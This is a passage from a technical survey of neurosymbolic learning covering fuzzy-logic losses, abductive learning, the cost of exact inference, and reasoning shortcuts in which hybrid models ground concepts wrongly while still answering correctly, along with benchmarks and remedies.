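where p is now a setting that the developer chooses. If three images satisfy a rule to degrees 1, 1 and 0.5, the result is 0.83 for p = 1 and 0.71 for p = 2, and it approaches the lowest value, 0.5, as p grows. A high setting stops many easy images from hiding one serious violation, but it also gives a single mislabelled image more influence.

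Conditional rules have a similar problem. "If there is a pedestrian, stop" counts as fully true for every image without a pedestrian, so the rule can score well on a dataset with many empty roads even if the car doesn't stop for pedestrians. *Logic Tensor Networks* therefore lets developers restrict a rule to the cases that meet its condition. In an example with three cases, one of which does not meet the condition, excluding that case lowers the score from 0.83 to 0.75.

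Some operators also give no gradient where it is most needed. If A and B both have a truth value of 0, a small change to either leaves their product at 0, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. Shifting the inputs slightly away from 0 and 1 fixes this but departs slightly from the original logic. Fuzzy operators still cause numerical and optimisation problems in training, which *sLTN* (2026), an extension of the method, discusses.

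### Abductive learning

Abduction is reasoning from an observation back to facts that would explain it. *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (2018) applied it to a network that had misread images. A logic program found a reading of the images that was consistent with the known answer, and the network then trained on that reading as if it were a label. Such inferred labels are called pseudo-labels. In the notation of Marconato and colleagues, the method chooses

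ĉ = argmin d(c̄, c′), over all c′ that entail y under the rules K,

where c̄ is the extractor's most likely assignment and d measures the distance between two assignments. The extractor then trains to predict ĉ.

In the driving example, c̄ is "red light, no pedestrian". If the label is "stop", c̄ already explains it and becomes the pseudo-label. If the label is "go", the only possible explanation is that there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian, so the method changes "red light" to false.

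An image labelled "stop" is harder to handle when the extractor detects neither a red light nor a pedestrian. A red light, a pedestrian or both would explain the label, and either one alone requires only one change to the extractor's output. According to *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025), the usual solution is to select the candidate most consistent with the extractor's current probabilities. Only one candidate is correct, and the others can introduce false labels that mislead training. The extractor's probabilities are also unreliable early in training.

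In 2019 Dai, Xu and colleagues, in *Bridging Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning by Abductive Learning*, compared abductive learning to Charles Bowditch's work on a Mayan calendar. Bowditch guessed the numbers behind unfamiliar glyphs from their appearance, then used calendar arithmetic to check which guesses were consistent. Their system similarly had to learn to read the symbols in handwritten equations and discover the unknown rules of calculation, given only whether each equation was correct. They limited how many symbols the logic program could revise at each step. Otherwise, the number of possible revisions would grow exponentially, and the program could make every equation fit by ignoring the images.

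Abductive learning has the advantage that the rules can stay in their original form. The network trains on ordinary labels, so the logic program that produced those labels does not have to be differentiable. Marra and colleagues consider it a misconception that hybrids in general need differentiable reasoning. DeepProbLog's successors, for example, only need the final probability to vary smoothly with the network's outputs.

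### Which designs guarantee a valid answer

The four methods also use the rules differently after training. Suppose the extractor gives a red light and a pedestrian a probability of 0.4 each.

| Method | How it produces the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic logic | Sums over all concept assignments | Stop, with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64 |
| Semantic loss | Takes the action directly from the network | Stop or go, depending on the network |
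| Logic Tensor Networks | Takes the most likely concept values, then the action that best satisfies the rule | Go |
| Abductive learning | Takes the most likely concept values, then deduces the action | Go |

Probabilistic logic gives the safer answer here because it keeps track of the uncertainty, whereas the two methods in the last rows discard it before they apply the rule. However, its answer can look odd in a log that rounds each concept to true or false, because the log will show no red light, no pedestrian and a decision to stop.

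According to Marconato and colleagues, probabilistic logic and abductive learning ensure valid answers because they apply the rules to every answer. The semantic loss only encourages validity during training, so even a network that reaches zero semantic loss on its training data may break the rules on new images. But the finished system is fast and uses little memory because it consists of the network alone.

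Xu and colleagues tested how well a semantic loss encourages a network to obey a rule, on the task of finding the shortest path through a small grid. Adding the loss raised the share of outputs that formed a connected path between the right two points from 7 to 70 per cent, and the share of completely correct answers from 6 to 29 per cent. This is a large improvement, but 30 per cent of outputs still broke a rule that a simple program could have checked.

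Logic Tensor Networks fall in between because they use the rules to choose an answer, but the most likely concept values may break a rule. For example, if the extractor's best guess is that one object is both a red and a green light, no choice of action can make the output consistent. Marconato and colleagues mention CCN+, a fuzzy-logic layer that ensures compliance, so the weakness is not inherent in fuzzy logic. None of these guarantees ensures that the concepts are grounded correctly.

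### Getting stuck in training

Gradient descent can settle in a local optimum, where no small change brings an improvement even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Marconato and colleagues report that Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning tend to be more prone to this than the methods that sum over all assignments. *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) shows that computing the sum exactly does not remove the problem.

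One version of abductive learning weighs every possible explanation by its probability instead of choosing one. In one experiment, a classifier had to tell birds from cats using only the number of cats in each pair of images. A count of 0 means both images show birds, and a count of 2 means both show cats, but a count of 1 does not reveal which image shows the cat. Only one labelling of the 256 training images fit all the counts.

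Suppose the classifier has the classes backwards, and gives the bird in a mixed pair a 0.8 probability of being a cat and the cat only 0.2. The correct explanation of the count then has a weight of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the reversed one 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. After rescaling, the reversed explanation gets 0.64/0.68 ≈ 0.94. The classifier is therefore trained towards a 0.94 probability that the bird is a cat, which is further from the truth than its original estimate of 0.8. Pairs of the same class pull it back towards the correct labels, but their influence may be too weak.

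When mixed pairs had 90 per cent of the weight in training, all 96 runs recovered every label. At 98 per cent, 25 of the 96 runs ended with every label reversed, and further training did not correct them. These 25 runs gave the wrong count for every pair of the same class, so a developer could have found the error by checking the training answers. Wrong groundings that satisfy all the rules are harder to find because they pass that check.

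The result extends beyond abductive learning because, as Gao and Jiang note, their method optimises a rescaled version of the semantic loss. Gradient descent on the semantic loss with the same classifier and data would face the same trap. So would DeepProbLog, which maximises the same sum when the rules and labels are the same. The proof assumes fixed image features and full-dataset updates, but training on small random batches produced nearly the same share of reversed runs.

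### The cost of exact inference

A scene described by k true-or-false concepts has 2ᵏ possible assignments of truth values, which is more than a billion when k is 30. Weighted model counting means adding up the probabilities of the assignments that satisfy a formula. This problem is #P-complete in general, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose individual solutions are easy to check. No known method is efficient in every case.

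Many formulas have a structure that makes the count much easier. If a car must stop when any of 30 objects is a pedestrian, and the objects are independent, a program can calculate the probability that the car must stop by multiplying the 30 probabilities that each object is not a pedestrian and subtracting the product from 1. The difficulty depends on both the number of concepts and how the rules connect them.

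Knowledge compilation is a general way to exploit such structure. A compiler rewrites the formula as a circuit of "and" and "or" gates in which the inputs to an "or" gate can never be true together and the inputs to an "and" gate share no concepts. A program can then compute the formula's probability by replacing every "or" with addition and every "and" with multiplication.

The driving rule shows why the rewriting is necessary. Replacing "or" with addition in "red light or pedestrian" gives 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, which is not a probability, because the case in which both are present counts twice. The compiled form is

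red light ∨ (¬red light ∧ pedestrian),

and this gives 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. A second pass through the circuit, in the opposite direction, supplies the gradients for training. Both passes take time proportional to the size of the circuit.

For each query, DeepProbLog finds the facts and rules the query depends on, then compiles them into a circuit. In the worst case, the circuit grows exponentially with the formula, so compilation does not remove the difficulty of model counting. Fuzzy logic avoids counting by evaluating each operator once. Abductive learning usually needs to find only one good explanation, although that search can also be slow.

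### Progress in scaling

*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid building the whole circuit by setting concepts one at a time and checking after each step whether the answer is settled. In the driving example, setting "red light" to true settles the answer as "stop" whatever the pedestrian value is, so P(stop) is between 0.9 and 1. A system that only has to choose between "stop" and "go" could end the search there. If it continues with "red light" false, checking both pedestrian values gives a P(stop) of exactly 0.92. The search can end at any time with guaranteed bounds on the exact probability, an advantage over approximations that keep a fixed number of likely explanations and ignore the rest.

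Valentin and colleagues tested their method on sums of two handwritten multi-digit numbers. The table gives the percentage of sums each system got right, and a dash means the system ran out of time. A-NeSI is an older method that trains a second neural network to approximate the probability calculation, and its row shows the best of three variants.

| Method | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits |
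|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 91 | – | – | – |
| DPNL, exact | 91 | 87 | 83 | – |
| DPNL, stopped early | 91 | 86 | 83 | 72 |
| A-NeSI | 90 | 78 | 66 | 70 |

Exact inference advanced from two-digit to four-digit numbers, and early stopping extended the range to eight digits. At four digits, early stopping cut the reasoning time per example from 6.1 to 0.27 seconds with almost no loss of accuracy. The comparison with A-NeSI is less clear because Valentin and colleagues trained the methods only briefly, whereas A-NeSI's developers had reported about 93 per cent accuracy on four-digit numbers after much longer training. At eight digits, DPNL's two-point lead is negligible because its accuracy had a standard deviation of 26 points across runs. A-NeSI was also more than 50 times as fast at that length.

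The limits are clearer in a Sudoku task, in which a system sees a completed grid of handwritten digits and decides whether it obeys the rules. A computer can easily check a grid of known digits, but a nine-by-nine grid of uncertain digits has 10⁸¹ possible readings. Exact DPNL ran out of time. With a digit recogniser trained in advance, the version of DPNL that stops early was right 76 per cent of the time and A-NeSI 72 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

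Exact inference also isn't always worth the extra time. In a task with only 120 combinations of leaf features, exact DPNL named 81 per cent of the plants correctly. REINFORCE, a standard method that learns from random samples, named 80 per cent correctly and took about two-thirds as long.

Other groups have worked on using graphics processors to speed up the calculation. Valentin and colleagues list KLAY (2025), which rearranges circuits so that the processor can evaluate many parts at once, and Lobster (2026), which compiles logic programs to run on it. Marra and colleagues point out that such tools shorten the calculation but don't change how fast it grows, and that building a large circuit can still be impossible.

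Some hybrids of neural networks and logical rules can scale to large problems. In protein design, researchers have replaced the sum over all assignments with many small calculations, each of which predicts one part of the molecule from the others. This allowed training on samples with several thousand interacting amino acids. However, the training signal is approximate, so the system still uses an exact solver to enforce the constraints when it proposes a design.

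## Reasoning shortcuts: right answers from wrongly grounded symbols

A reasoning shortcut is a wrong grounding of concepts that still yields answers that are correct and follow the rules on the training data. Checking answers on that data therefore cannot reveal a shortcut, although a similar check would have exposed the reversed birds and cats in Gao and Jiang's experiment.

### A swap that costs nothing

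If the extractor in the driving example has learned to label pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians, the car still stops exactly when it should, because the two concepts are interchangeable in the rule (pedestrian ∨ red light) ⇔ stop.

| True scene | Extractor's output | Ordinary car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go (correct) | Go (correct) |
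| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop (correct) | Stop (wrong) |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop (correct) | Go (wrong) |
| Both | Both | Stop (correct) | Stop (correct) |

Every action in the third column is correct, so the swapped extractor has the same training loss as a correct one, and the loss does not push gradient descent from one to the other. The last column covers the emergency vehicle that Marra and colleagues discuss. Marconato and colleagues' 2025 overview gives an exception that lets an ambulance pass a red light in an emergency if there is no pedestrian. With the swapped extractor, the ambulance waits at red lights on empty roads and drives at pedestrians.

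An extractor could also merge the two concepts by labelling both pedestrians and red lights as red lights. This would be harder to notice in a test drive, because the ambulance would pass red lights on empty roads as intended and the fault would appear only when someone stepped into the road.

A one-way rule allows an even simpler failure. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) points out that a model can satisfy "if P then Q" without learning Q by always setting P to false. The risk is greatest when training relies mostly on rules instead of labelled answers. With the two-way driving rule and labelled actions, the extractor must report at least one of the two concepts for every "stop" image, but it can still report the wrong one.

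### Why unlimited data does not help

Write f\*(x) for the true concept values of an image x, f(x) for the values the extractor gives it, and β for the reasoning layer. Marconato and colleagues show that a hybrid reaches the maximum likelihood exactly when

β(f(x)) = β(f\*(x))

for practically every input x. Training on answers only tests this equation and never compares f with f\* directly. Now suppose the rules send two different concept assignments to the same answer, so that β(c) = β(c′) although c ≠ c′. Then

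β ∘ f = β ∘ f\* does not imply f = f\*.

The proof constructs a counterexample by changing a correct extractor's output from c to c′ on every image whose true assignment is c. The new extractor is wrong about all those images, but every answer stays the same and so does the likelihood, so maximum likelihood can't single out the intended extractor. This non-identifiability result holds even with correct and complete rules and unlimited, error-free data. It assumes that the network can represent any mapping from images to concepts.

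In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) count the mappings that give the right answers when the training data contain every combination of concepts. If n combinations lead to the same answer, the extractor can map each of them to any of the n without changing that answer. This gives nⁿ possible mappings for that answer, and the total is the product over all answers.

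In the driving example, one of the four combinations of "pedestrian" and "red light" leads to "go" and three lead to "stop". This gives 1¹ × 3³ = 27 mappings, only one of which is correct. If the schema also contains "green light", which the rule does not mention, two combinations lead to "go" and six to "stop", giving 2² × 6⁶ = 186,624 mappings. A more detailed schema therefore makes the problem worse unless it comes with rules or data that fix the meaning of the new concepts.

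### Sixty ways to read four digits

The digit-addition task from DeepProbLog has the same problem, although its rule is exact arithmetic. Consider a training set with only two examples: images of a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and images of a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. One network reads each image separately, so it has to learn a value m for each of the four shapes. The labels require

m(4) + m(5) = 9 and m(3) + m(2) = 5.

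With digits from 0 to 9, the first equation has 10 solutions and the second has 6. No shape appears in both equations, so any solution of one can be combined with any solution of the other. That gives 10 × 6 = 60 mappings that fit, of which one is intended. Marconato and colleagues give an example of an unintended mapping, in which the network reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. It gets both training sums right, but it would output 7 instead of 6 for a 4 and a 2.

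Two more examples remove the ambiguity. A pair of 5s with the label 10 forces m(5) = 5 and therefore m(4) = 4, which leaves 6 mappings. A 5 and a 3 with the label 8 then force m(3) = 3 and m(2) = 2. A million more images of the original two pairs, in every kind of handwriting, would leave all 60 mappings in place because they would add no new combinations of digits.

The extra examples are so informative because the network has to read a 5 the same way wherever it appears. A network that takes in both images at once could learn the pair of 5s as a special case and still misread a 5 in other pairs. It could also report the two digits in the wrong order, since 4 + 5 = 5 + 4.

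### The four causes

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues gave a more general count that also covers incomplete data. Let α be a mapping from true concept assignments to learned ones. The mappings that fit are those for which

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every true assignment g in the training data.

The number of such mappings depends on the rules, the combinations in the data, the training objective and the architecture of the extractor.

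How much a correct answer reveals about the concepts depends on the rule. With two yes-or-no concepts, the rule y = 2c₁ + c₂ gives a different answer for each of the four combinations, so correct answers guarantee correct concepts. The rule y = c₁ ∨ c₂ gives the same answer for three of them. Most practical rules are closer to the second because they are meant to reduce many situations to a few actions. BDD-OIA, the dashcam dataset behind the driving example, has 21 yes-or-no concepts, which allow about two million combinations, but only four actions.

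The standard objective rewards only correct answers. In the addition example, a network could read both 2 and 5 as 4, 3 as 1, and 4 as 5. Both training sums would still be correct, but the network would no longer distinguish a 2 from a 5. Adding an objective that requires this distinction, such as reconstructing the image from the concepts, would rule out this mapping, but not one that gives each digit its own wrong label.

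The architecture determines which mappings the network can learn. Suppose the task is to say whether two handwritten bits differ, and the data contain all four combinations. An extractor that reads both bits together can fit the data with 16 different mappings. If the same network reads each bit separately, only two remain, the correct one and the one that swaps 0 and 1.

Restricting the architecture can remove the problem, as Kaifu Wang and colleagues proved in a result summarised by Marconato and colleagues. The result applies when one network reads each of k inputs separately, and k copies of one concept value never give the same answer as k copies of another. The concept error then shrinks towards zero with the answer error, at worst in proportion to the k-th root of the answer error. Adding two digits meets the second condition because the sums 0 + 0, 1 + 1, up to 9 + 9 are all different.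 The two-bit task does not, since two 0s and two 1s both count as "the same". The non-identifiability result is therefore less of a threat when a scene divides easily into separate objects of one type. A dashcam image is harder to divide because the system must first find the objects.

Switching training methods does little to prevent reasoning shortcuts. Probabilistic logic, fuzzy logic and abductive learning all give the same answer once the extractor is certain of its concept values, so a shortcut that assigns definite values satisfies all three.

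### The measured gap between answers and concepts

The theory shows that shortcuts exist, and in 2023 Marconato and colleagues tested whether gradient descent still tends to find the intended concepts. They trained DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks on data containing every combination of concepts, until they had 30 runs of each method with near-perfect likelihood. On a task that asks whether the number of 1s among three bits is odd, every run learned a shortcut. On digit addition, 97 per cent of runs did so with DeepProbLog, 83 per cent with the semantic loss and 100 per cent with Logic Tensor Networks. When they changed the extractors to process each bit or digit separately, no run learned a shortcut on either task.

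Reading each digit separately was not enough once the data were incomplete. In a second experiment, the training set contained only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Both kinds of pair have even sums, so a network can swap even and odd digits and still get the sums right. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of a system's detections that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The table also includes DeepProbLog's results on BDD-OIA.

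| Task | Method | Score on answers | Score on concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd digits | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Even and odd digits | Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Even and odd digits | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |

Random guessing among ten digits would score about 10 on concepts. A score near zero means the networks were consistently wrong, in a way that could not be detected from the sums.

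The gap on BDD-OIA is harder to interpret, because real street scenes are difficult to recognise even without shortcuts. An extractor that Marconato and colleagues trained directly on labelled concepts scored only 60.3, partly because the dataset's labels for some concepts are poor. Training on actions alone therefore lowered concept quality by about 21 points, and the rest of the shortfall has other causes. There was still clear evidence of merging, because for some actions DeepProbLog mapped every true combination of concepts to a single predicted combination.

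Adding concept labels to DeepProbLog's training raised its concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its action score from 71.4 to 68.2. Developers usually choose between versions by task accuracy, so they would pick the one trained without concept labels, even though its concept score is lower.

### The ambulance test

BDD-OIA consists of real recordings, so researchers can't easily use it to test what happens when the traffic rules change. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* therefore included a version with computer-generated street scenes in rsbench, the benchmark it introduced in 2024. The benchmark's developers trained each of five kinds of system ten times on ordinary traffic rules, then tested them under rules that let an ambulance cross red lights.

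Two of the systems were hybrids. A third was a concept bottleneck model, a network that predicts named concepts and derives its answer from them through a learned layer instead of given rules. It needs some concept labels, and here it had about 700 labelled examples. The other two were an ordinary network and one using image features from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. The table gives average F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

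| System | Actions, ordinary rules | Concepts | Actions, ambulance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 82 | 46 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 60 | 61 | 45 |
| Ordinary network | 93 | 44 | 47 |
| Network with CLIP features | 90 | 43 | 81 |

A hybrid with correct concepts would have needed only the new rules to choose the right actions. DeepProbLog lost 18 points and Logic Tensor Networks lost 10, as one would expect if many of their concepts were wrong.

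The purely learned systems did not have better concepts, and the ordinary network lost the most under the new rules. Shortcuts therefore remove an advantage that hybrids were supposed to have, but the test does not show that hybrids are more fragile. The concept scores in the last two rows are less certain because these networks have no explicit concepts, so the researchers had to estimate them from the networks' internal activity.

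Later work has reduced the problem without solving it. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) reports that anchoring each concept to a few labelled examples led to significantly better concepts on the even-and-odd task, a geometric-pattern task and BDD-OIA. But Marconato and colleagues compared ten kinds of remedy in their overview and found that none of those tried on BDD-OIA prevented every shortcut there. They also say it is hard to gauge how common shortcuts are outside benchmarks.

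### What shortcuts damage

By definition, a shortcut does not change accuracy on familiar data. In systems that apply the rules to every answer, the answers also still follow the rules. Marconato and colleagues conclude that a hybrid with shortcuts is still usable if it only has to give accurate, rule-abiding answers on the task it was trained for.

Wrongly grounded concepts cause problems when they are reused, as in the ambulance case or in further training. Suppose developers add the concept "stop sign" to the driving system with the swapped concepts, along with a rule that the car must stop at one. The extractor may learn to treat stop signs as red lights, since both require the car to stop, and the old error would then spread to a new symbol.

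Learning agents can make the same mistake when they act over time. In one game that the overview describes, an agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem before it reaches a door, while avoiding lava. The order of the two objects does not matter, so the agent can confuse "pickaxe" with "gem" and still earn the full reward. In 2024, Elena Umili and colleagues found very large numbers of such shortcuts in commonly used task descriptions. The swaps did not harm learning on a single task, but they can harm it when the agent must reuse its concepts in other tasks.

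Explanations also suffer, as in the earlier case of the car that stops for a pedestrian and cites a red light.

Reasoning shortcuts can also undermine formal verification, though less obviously. An engineer may want to prove that a car always stops when there is a pedestrian in the road. The proof needs a formal definition of "pedestrian", which in neurosymbolic verification comes from a trained concept extractor. If the extractor has swapped pedestrians and red lights, the engineer can prove that the car stops whenever the symbol "pedestrian" is true, but this only shows that it stops at red lights. The ambulance would pass the same check, since its rule never lets it go when the symbol is true. The proof contains no logical error, so rechecking it would not reveal the problem.

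### When the system learns the rules too

Some hybrids learn their rules from data, and concept bottleneck models learn the layer that turns concepts into answers. Such models can learn a wrong concept along with a wrong rule that compensates for it, which Marconato and colleagues call a joint reasoning shortcut.

In their example, a system must predict whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data contain every combination of even and odd digits except an even digit followed by an odd one. A system could code even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, then subtract the second code from the first. This correctly gives 0 when both digits are even or both are odd, and 1 when an odd digit is followed by an even one. But for an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives −1, which is not a possible answer. A system with the correct rule built in would still answer "odd" here, even if it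 had swapped the names of even and odd.

Every ordinary shortcut, paired with the correct rule, is also a joint shortcut, but there can be vastly more joint shortcuts because the rule can vary too. Some are harmless. If a system calls pedestrians "concept 7" and its learned rule stops the car for concept 7, someone only has to rename the symbol. The harmful ones are harder to prevent than ordinary shortcuts. According to the overview, even labelled concepts are not enough to prevent them, because a system can learn accurate concepts and still combine them with the wrong rule. Fixed rules therefore give some protection, which is a reason to write them by hand.

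### Diagnosis after training

The most direct test compares the extractor's output with concept labels on a sample of images. A table of true against predicted concepts would show if the extractor had swapped "pedestrian" and "red light". Summary numbers can miss such a swap. For example, rsbench measures collapse, the share of concept values that a system never uses, and finds that DeepProbLog used only about half of the digits on the even-and-odd task. But a network that only swaps 0 and 1 still uses every value, so its collapse score is perfect.

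Developers who lack concept labels can train several systems to high accuracy and compare the concepts they learn. If the systems classify different things as pedestrians, at least one has learned a shortcut. Matching concepts don't rule out a shortcut, since all the systems may have learned the same one.

A single system's confidence is a poor guide to whether its concepts are well grounded, because hybrids tend to be very confident even about badly grounded ones, and training often rewards this. Suppose an extractor that treats concepts as independent is unsure whether an image shows a pedestrian or a red light, and gives each a probability of 0.5. The probability of "stop" is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the system can improve its score by becoming certain of either one, even the wrong one.

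### Counting shortcuts in advance

Developers can also look for shortcuts before training, because the number of shortcuts depends only on the rules, the concept combinations in the data and any restrictions on the extractor. Listing all the mappings is impractical for most tasks, since their number grows doubly exponentially with the number of concepts. The rsbench tool countrss instead encodes the conditions a mapping must meet as a logical formula, with one solution for each mapping that fits. It then counts the solutions with a model counter, which for larger tasks gives an estimate that is close to the true number with high probability.

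The counts can depend heavily on the data. For the rule "all three bits are 1", countrss counted 6 mappings that fit data containing every combination. These are the possible orderings of the three bits, including the correct one. With a single training example, it counted 48 if the answer was "yes" and 336 if it was "no", because many more combinations lead to "no".

Marconato and colleagues report a proof that if the count shows that only the correct mapping fits, any system reaching the maximum likelihood must have correct concepts. The proof covers probabilistic logic, and fuzzy logic with suitable operators, and it rules out mixtures of mappings as well as single incorrect ones. But it applies to a perfectly trained system and assumes the developer's description of the task is accurate.

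### Certifying that no shortcut exists

A developer may only need to know whether any shortcuts exist. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats this as a constraint problem in which each network output must receive one concept and every rule must hold. The procedure first checks that the intended mapping satisfies the rules, then excludes that mapping and searches for another solution. Any solution it finds is a shortcut that the developer can inspect. If no other solution exists, the procedure certifies that the rules allow only the intended mapping.

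A full search is necessary because simpler checks, such as testing whether any two concepts can trade places as "pedestrian" and "red light" can, may miss shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues give a counterexample with three outputs, in which each value must be one more than the one before, with 0 following 2. The intended values are 0, 1, 2. Exchanging any two of them breaks a rule, but 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 satisfy every rule.

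They proved that the question is coNP-complete, so no known method answers it quickly in every case. In practice, each of the eight rsbench tasks they tried took less than a second, with the search limited to 10,000 solutions. The table shows five of these tasks, with and without the requirement that every output receive a different concept.

| Task | Shortcuts, any mapping | Shortcuts, one-to-one mappings only |
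|---|---|---|
| Adding digits from 0 to 4, few pairs | 2 | 0 |
| Systems of digit equations | 4 | 0 |
| Even and odd digits | 35 | 1 |
| Geometric patterns (simplified) | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| BDD-OIA | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

The shortcut counts for the last two tasks come from very small training sets. Takemura and colleagues used two to eight artificial examples for each task that did not involve handwritten digits. More examples can only remove shortcuts, so the full BDD-OIA training set may allow fewer than the table shows. A count of zero is more informative because adding correct data cannot change it.

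The standard certificate covers only one-to-one mappings, so it can miss shortcuts that merge concepts. In the first task, the training pairs are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The procedure certifies this task as free of shortcuts, but a network could read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. It would then compute the correct sums, 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. The certificate does not cover this mapping because 2 and 4 are both read as 3. Results from BDD-OIA and rsbench show that trained hybrids often merge concepts in this way. Developers should therefore run the search without the one-to-one requirement, unless something else in the system prevents merging.

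## Methods for making learned symbols mean what their names say

When a search finds shortcuts, developers can add information that rules some of them out. In the digit example, a network learns from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and 60 ways of reading the four digits fit both. The table shows how many remain after developers add different kinds of information, for a network that reads each digit separately and fits its training data perfectly.

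| Added to the two sums | Mappings left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| A requirement that different digits get different values | 36 |
| Whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| A label for the 4 | 6 |
| The product of the digits | 4 |
| The product, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |
| Labels for the 4 and the 3 | 1 |

### Labelling the concepts

Concept supervision is the most direct remedy. People label the concept values of some training examples, and developers add a penalty for wrong concepts to the loss. Labelling the 4 also determines the 5, because the two must add up to 9, and leaves only the six possible readings of the 3 and the 2. Labelling the 3 then determines the 2 as well.

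Labels help less if the extractor processes a whole scene at once, because it can treat each combination of concepts as a special case. Marconato and colleagues calculated in 2023 that if people label v of the n combinations that lead to the same answer, n^(n − v) mappings remain for that answer. In the driving example, three combinations lead to "stop". Labelling one reduces the 27 possible mappings to 9, labelling two reduces them to 3, and labelling all three leaves only the correct one. Full coverage of BDD-OIA would require labelling about two million combinations.

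Developers can need fewer labels if they choose carefully what to label. Takemura and colleagues proved that in favourable cases the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of mappings, and that labelling every ambiguous concept is always enough. Developers can also label only the distinctions that matter. For example, a self-driving car must distinguish pedestrians from red lights, but it may not need to distinguish between kinds of obstacle blocking the road.

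### Adding rules

Adding a rule can break the symmetry between two concepts without any labels. In their 2025 overview, Marconato and colleagues suggest a rule that a red light and a green light cannot both be present. If the training data include a pedestrian crossing in front of a green light, an extractor that classifies pedestrians as red lights would output both a red and a green light, which the rule forbids.

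However, an extractor can still make the opposite mistake and call every red light a pedestrian, because the rule allows a pedestrian to appear with a light of any colour. This error is less dangerous, since the ambulance would wait at red lights on empty roads but would still stop for people. The rule is also false for photographs of many ordinary junctions.

Adding rules requires an expert who can find the ambiguity and knows a true rule that removes it. Sometimes no such rule exists. Addition, for example, is already fully specified, so any further constraint on the digits would change the task. Takemura and colleagues give an algorithm that repairs a set of rules by adding constraints until only the intended mapping is left. The algorithm needs at most as many steps as there are shortcuts, but finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. In their introductory example, the added constraint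 fixes the value of one network output, so it amounts to a concept label.

### Training on several tasks

Developers can also train one extractor on several tasks that use the same concepts. This rules out mappings that give wrong answers on any of them.

Suppose the training data for the digit example also include a label for whether the first digit is larger. The 4 must now get a lower value than the 5, which leaves 5 of the 10 readings of that pair. The 3 must get a higher value than the 2, which leaves 3 of the 6 readings, so 5 × 3 = 15 mappings fit the data.

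If the data give the product instead, the first pair must add up to 9 and multiply to 20, so its values are 4 and 5 in some order. The second pair must add up to 5 and multiply to 6, so its values are 2 and 3 in some order. A network can read 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 without changing the sum or the product, and it can swap 2 and 3 in the same way. It can make either swap, both or neither, so 4 mappings fit the data. The overview is therefore mistaken when it states that only the intended mapping gives both the right sums and the right products. Adding the comparison leaves only the correct mapping, because the comparison depends on the order of the digits.

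Training on both sums and products is enough to teach a system the correct digits when the pairs overlap in the right way. In 2023 Marconato and colleagues trained systems on the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). The sums alone allow one shortcut, which reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. The products alone force 0 to be read correctly but leave 2 unconstrained. Together they allow only the correct mapping. The results matched this analysis. With sums alone, DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks scored about 0 out of 100 on concepts. With products alone they scored between 38 and 78, and with both tasks they scored at least 98.

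In the driving example, the ambulance rules could serve as the second task. If the training data also gave the correct action for an ambulance in an emergency, 4 of the 27 mappings would fit. All 4 report a pedestrian whenever there is one, and they differ only in whether they also report a red light beside the pedestrian. This requires a second set of answers for the same images. It is hard to know in advance which extra tasks will help, and the overview lists the design of such tasks as an open problem.

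### Prototypes

Prototypes need fewer labels than full concept supervision. The network represents each image as a point in a space of features, and the prototype of a concept is the average position of a few labelled examples. The probability of a concept then depends on how close a new image lies to its prototype, typically through

P(c | x) = exp(−d(x, c)) / Σ exp(−d(x, c′)), summed over all candidate concepts c′,

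where d is the distance. If an image is at distance 1 from the prototype for 4 and distance 3 from the prototype for 9, and these are the only candidates, it is a 4 with probability 0.88.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia proved that, with this approach, one labelled example per concept removes as many shortcuts as full concept supervision, provided the images of each concept form a separate cluster. In the digit example, four labelled images would be enough. The guarantee doesn't hold if the clusters overlap, which is more likely for a distant pedestrian in a crowded street than for a handwritten 4.

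### Reconstruction and contrastive learning

Some remedies need no extra labels. One is a reconstruction penalty, under which a second network must redraw the input from the concepts and separate variables for style, such as handwriting. The penalty rules out mappings that merge digits, which leaves 36 of the 60. In the driving example, it reduces the 27 mappings to 3! = 6, which still include the swap of pedestrians and red lights.

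The penalty does not help if the style variables also encode the identity of the digit, because the second network could then redraw the image without using the concepts. The penalty also makes training slower and harder. To redraw a street scene from its concepts, a system would have to separate each pedestrian from the background, which may require extra labels showing where the objects are.

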